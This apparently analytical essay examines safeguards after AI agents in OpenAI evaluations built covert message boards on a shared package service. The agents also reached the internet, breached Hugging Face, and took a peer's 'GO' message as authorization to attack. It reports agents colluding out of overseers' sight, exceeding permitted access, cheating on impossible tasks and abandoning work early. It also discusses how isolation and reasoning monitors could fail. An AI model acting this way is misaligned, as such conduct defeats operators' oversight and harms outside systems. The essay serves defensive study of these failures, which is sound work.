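Frequent changes slow the computer down. *Methodologies for Quantifying (Re-)randomization Security and Timing under JIT-ROP* (2019), a study of attacks that read a program's memory while it runs, treats the interval between changes as a trade-off between hindering the attacker and keeping the program fast.

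Moving the target helps much less against plain guessing. An attacker who can rule out wrong guesses needs 128.5 tries on average to find a target fixed at one of 256 positions. If the target moves to a random position after every guess, the average rises to 256, which is only about twice as many.

### Shuffling a service that everyone must use

ASLR works because the system can give a program the locations of its own parts while hiding them from an attacker. An operator of AI agents can't hide a service's location this way, because the agent that might leave a note is the same one that needs to find the service to install a package.

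The operator could give every instance a different address for the service, but if all the addresses lead to the same storage, a note left through one address is visible through the others. Package names have to stay the same, or installations fail.

Other features, such as the order in which the service lists its contents, could vary without much harm. On OpenAI's main July board, newcomers saw the messages first because the usual tool listed names in reverse alphabetical order. If each agent had instead received a million entries in its own random order and read 1,000 of them, it would have had a 0.1% chance of seeing a message when the board held only one, but a 70% chance of seeing at least one when it held 1,188, the number there after three hours. Shuffling would therefore have been most useful at the beginning, when it might have kept the board from growing at all. It would have done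 little against agents that could search the service for particular words.

Clearing the service regularly is the closest equivalent of a moving target, since it limits how long a note stays useful, but it has to happen very often. Suppose visitors arrive at random, one an hour on average, the first always leaves a note, and any later visitor finds it. If the operator clears the notes every hour, the chance that at least two visitors arrive between clearings is 26% for any given hour and about 99.9% over a day. For an even chance of a day without contact, the operator would have to clear the notes every three or four minutes. If the service keeps notes and packages in the same storage, it would also have to fetch the packages again each time.

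Private storage would prevent meetings more simply than randomization. If the service showed each instance only what that instance had written, instances could not read each other's notes, even if they all used the same predictable names.

### The July rebuild as an unplanned test

OpenAI's rebuild of Artifactory on 6 July was nearly a test of moving the target. The rebuild erased the notes, and the shared login was withdrawn with it, but agents in the next large evaluation were exchanging messages again within about 20 hours.

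Internet access returned in a similar way. OpenAI lists three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service. An attempt shortly after midnight on 8 July succeeded, about three hours after the first agents whose transcripts METR studied had started.

So the agents did not need the old notes or the old location to build a new board. It is much less clear whether they would have built one without the earlier boards, since their model had trained while those boards existed.

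Artifactory also remained a bottleneck, because blocked agents could still reach it and little else. OpenAI changed the login, the permitted requests and the stored contents at once, then launched tens of thousands of agents, many with tasks they couldn't complete. No comparable group used the service before the changes, so we can't tell whether the changes delayed the boards or made them less likely.

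The rebuild is even weaker evidence about randomizing each instance separately, because it gave every instance the same new layout. Copies that searched in the same way could still meet. ASLR would likewise be a poor defence if it gave every computer the same new layout.

A better experiment would compare two versions of a model, one trained with a message board available and one trained without. Researchers could run both versions on an ordinary shared service, on one that shuffled its layout for each instance, and on separate services. If instances of the version trained without a board still made contact on the shuffled service, shared storage alone would be enough to explain a new board. OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

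### Separate services

An agent with its own copy of the package service can search it indefinitely without finding anything from another agent. A large launch could require 20,000 copies of the service, or one shared, read-only package store with private space for each instance's own files.

The common store would have to be one that agents cannot change, even through read requests. In July, agents left messages by asking Artifactory for pages with invented names. An operator can prevent this by filling the store beforehand and letting no request alter it, but agents can then install only what the operator thought to include.

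Dividing the instances into groups is a less demanding compromise. Suppose 20,000 instances each have a 0.1% chance of visiting the part of the service where they could meet.

| Instances sharing each service | Number of services | Chance that at least two visitors share a service |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | Almost certain |
| 100 | 200 | About 60% |
| 10 | 2,000 | About 9% |
| 1 | 20,000 | 0 |

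Isolating agents in groups of 100 would often still let some of them meet, but no conversation could include more than 100 agents, compared with about 1,200 on OpenAI's main board. The benefit shrinks if visits are common. At a visit rate of 6%, about the highest that the published figures for July allow, a group of 100 would have six visitors on average.

### Closed networks and the removal of Artifactory

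Separate package services would not have stopped the agents that met on public websites. To stop them, an operator has to control the network. OpenAI says its high-risk work may no longer reach the internet, directly or through another system. If a task needs web pages, agents may use only a service that keeps copies of them. OpenAI decides case by case whether other work may fetch live pages. One set of controls surrounds each sandbox and another surrounds the wider group of computers.

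A service meant for reading web pages needs the same care as a package store, because it may also let agents write to the outside world. On 26 May, agents used OpenAI's earlier version of such a service to create a repository on Hugging Face.

OpenAI wants its layers of protection to be independent, so that an agent must defeat all of them. Two layers that each fail against 10% of attacks will both fail against 1% if their failures are unrelated, but against 10% if the same attacks defeat both. Eckhardt and Lee's work suggests that building the layers separately won't by itself make their failures unrelated.

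OpenAI also took the most direct step available, blocking the research sandboxes from Artifactory on 20 July and later removing the service from that environment completely. Agents there can no longer use it to leave notes. But OpenAI has to supply software some other way, and any replacement that several agents can change could become the next meeting place.

Taking tools away can also make more tasks impossible, as the lack of internet access did for the agent with the spreadsheet task on 8 May. If an operator closes the network without checking which tasks need it, more agents may be left with tasks they can't complete. Those agents would have more reason to look for a place to meet, although fewer such places would exist.

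### Impossible tasks and permission to stop

Agents that can finish their work have less reason to stray from it. Of the tasks discussed on the July board, 93% had not been solved by any OpenAI model. If the same share of the board's 1,200 participants came from those tasks, leaving the tasks out would have reduced the number of participants to about 84, which is still plenty for a conversation. This estimate is rough because some tasks may have drawn more agents than others.

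Removing every unsolved task would damage the test, because a task that defeats today's models may only be very hard. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Mythos Preview kept solving new ExploitGym tasks well after the usual two-hour limit. They also lack verified solutions for some tasks, so it is difficult to tell which are impossible. Training has a similar problem. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty exercises but finds it difficult to guarantee that every one can be solved as intended, because of unstable systems and subtle errors.

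A prompt's wording can be easier to fix. *CheatBench* (2026), which compares cheating by nine AI agents, includes a chess task whose original prompt asked agents to beat the best chess programs. Cheating fell sharply when the researchers instead asked the agents to demonstrate their ability against other players.

An operator can also tell agents not to cheat. *Truthgate* (2026) describes coding tasks whose visible tests no correct program can pass, so any pass must involve cheating. Four one-sentence notices each cut Claude Sonnet's cheating by 64% to 95%, with no measurable drop in honest passes. In *CheatBench*, short instructions such as "Don't cheat!" reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

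Asking a model beforehand what it would do is a poor substitute for checking the tasks. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas but cheated in 86% of 120 runs on impossible coding tasks. The two parts of the study used different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

OpenAI says it is going beyond instructions by expanding its use of graders that reward agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Agents could learn from this to give up on hard tasks. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for a solution, *s* points for stopping and nothing for failing. It does better to stop whenever it thinks its chance of success is below *s*. The best model solved only about 17% of the ExploitGym tasks within two hours, so a reward of 0.2 points for stopping could end many attempts that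 had some chance of success. Giving credit for stopping only when the task was impossible would reduce this problem, but would require a way to identify those tasks.

Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 already stops early, often judging a bug unusable and ending its attempt. It averaged 14 minutes per task and solved seven tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 averaged 67 minutes and solved 15. In a few other runs, agents that judged the assigned bug unusable looked for a completely different weakness. Wang and colleagues reported this in May, two months before agents in the same position built the main July board.

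These experiments support the claim that fewer agents cheat when they have better tasks and clearer instructions. Fewer agents should then search a shared service, but none of the experiments measured whether agents met.

### Agents that distrust strangers

Training could also target the later steps, so that an agent that finds a note doesn't answer it or follow its instructions. OpenAI concluded that its agents were not careful enough about whom they worked with. One agent recognised that it should not attack real systems and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and continued.

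OpenAI is building training exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorized instructions and to keep to their original task when they come across persuasive peers or exposed passwords. It has not published results for these exercises.

Training agents to distrust instructions would solve only part of the problem. In the wiki game of Tan and colleagues, copies of Qwen3-8B used nearly every answer they found, and these answers were information rather than instructions. Training would therefore also have to cover the use of unauthorized information. Agents would also have to leave no notes of their own, since an agent that distrusts others could still inform them.

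An agent that rejected every message from other agents would be useless for group work, which OpenAI also trains its models to do through an official tool. Agents need a reliable way to tell an approved message from one that only looks official. The signatures that agents invented on 13 July could not provide this, since they showed who had written a message but not whether OpenAI had authorized it.

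### Finding the weaknesses first

If copies of a model tend to find the same weaknesses, the developer can run the model beforehand and fix the ones it finds. These tests are most likely to reveal the weaknesses that many copies would find. A weakness that 10% of runs find has about a 90% chance of appearing within 22 tests, because 1 − 0.9²² is about 0.90. A model told to search for weaknesses should find them more often than one that comes across them during another task.

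Models can find weaknesses that nobody has pointed out. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 had obtained 90 of its 210 flags through something other than the bug it had been told to use. Claude Mythos Preview did the same for 69 of its 226 flags.

Testing with several models finds more than testing with one. Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks as intended and GPT-5.5 solved 120, including 91 that Mythos Preview had also solved, so together they solved 186. If their successes had been unrelated, both models would have solved only about 21 of the same tasks. Littlewood and Miller's work would predict this larger overlap when the same tasks are easier for both models.

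OpenAI says it is developing tools that use its own models to regularly attack its research systems. The tests must be repeated because engineers keep changing the systems and may accidentally open new gaps. The company needs computing time and secure places to run them, and it must protect the working attacks they produce.

Testers looking for possible meeting places should report not just programming errors but every place where one instance can leave something that another can read, even if both are acting within the system's rules. A tester that reported only programming errors would have missed the May board, which relied on ordinary permissions.

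### What OpenAI reports about its safeguards

OpenAI has published two figures suggesting that its current safeguards would have changed events in July. METR examined neither, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded safeguards and planned remedies. OpenAI is therefore the only source for both figures and for how far the new isolation and training have progressed.

The first is that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks "can drop over 100x" with the instructions and surrounding software, or harness, that OpenAI uses in its products. In one passage of its technical report, OpenAI attributes this result to ChatGPT's harness. In another, it attributes the result to the harness of Codex, its coding agent, and calls the experiments preliminary.

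OpenAI gives neither the underlying rates nor the number of runs. If 3% of runs without the production harness compromised infrastructure, a hundredfold drop would bring the rate to 0.03%. It takes about 10,000 runs with no cases to be 95% confident that the rate is below that. The word "can" also makes it unclear whether the drop was typical or the largest that OpenAI saw.

The result is larger than the one in *Truthgate*, where cheating fell by 64% to 95%, making it about three to 20 times rarer. A complete harness may well achieve more than a single sentence does, and the two tests measured different behavior. OpenAI did not report how its harness affected communication between agents. If participation in the July board had also fallen a hundredfold, about 12 agents would have remained.

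Using a production setup in every evaluation would hide the capabilities that evaluations are supposed to measure. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's default safety filters on, the filters blocked it before its first action in 88.2% of cases, and it made no progress towards an attack in the rest. To measure what a model can do, developers will sometimes have to remove such protections, and those runs most need isolation.

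The second figure comes from OpenAI, which says its current monitoring, in which other models read an agent's reasoning, would have given more than a day's warning before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI tested the monitors on records of the incident after improving them with the incident in mind, which is easier than recognising an unfamiliar problem. It has not said how many false alarms they would raise. If they wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 harmless runs, responders would have 200 alerts to check.

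An alert a day before the break-in might also have come too late to prevent the meeting. The first known disclosure of data from Hugging Face's servers was at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. By METR's timing, the main board's first message was more than 53 hours earlier, so an alert could have come 29 hours after that message and still fit OpenAI's claim. Within three hours of that message, 53 agents were posting. OpenAI says the monitors would have caught the "initial relevant activity" but does not specify which activity that was.

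An alert also has to lead to action. Staff responding to the alert on 27 June knew about the message board but let the evaluation continue. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI says that making these changes meant pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, moving staff to security and alignment work, and using much more computing power for monitoring. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and some research could not restart until engineers had upgraded the systems it used.
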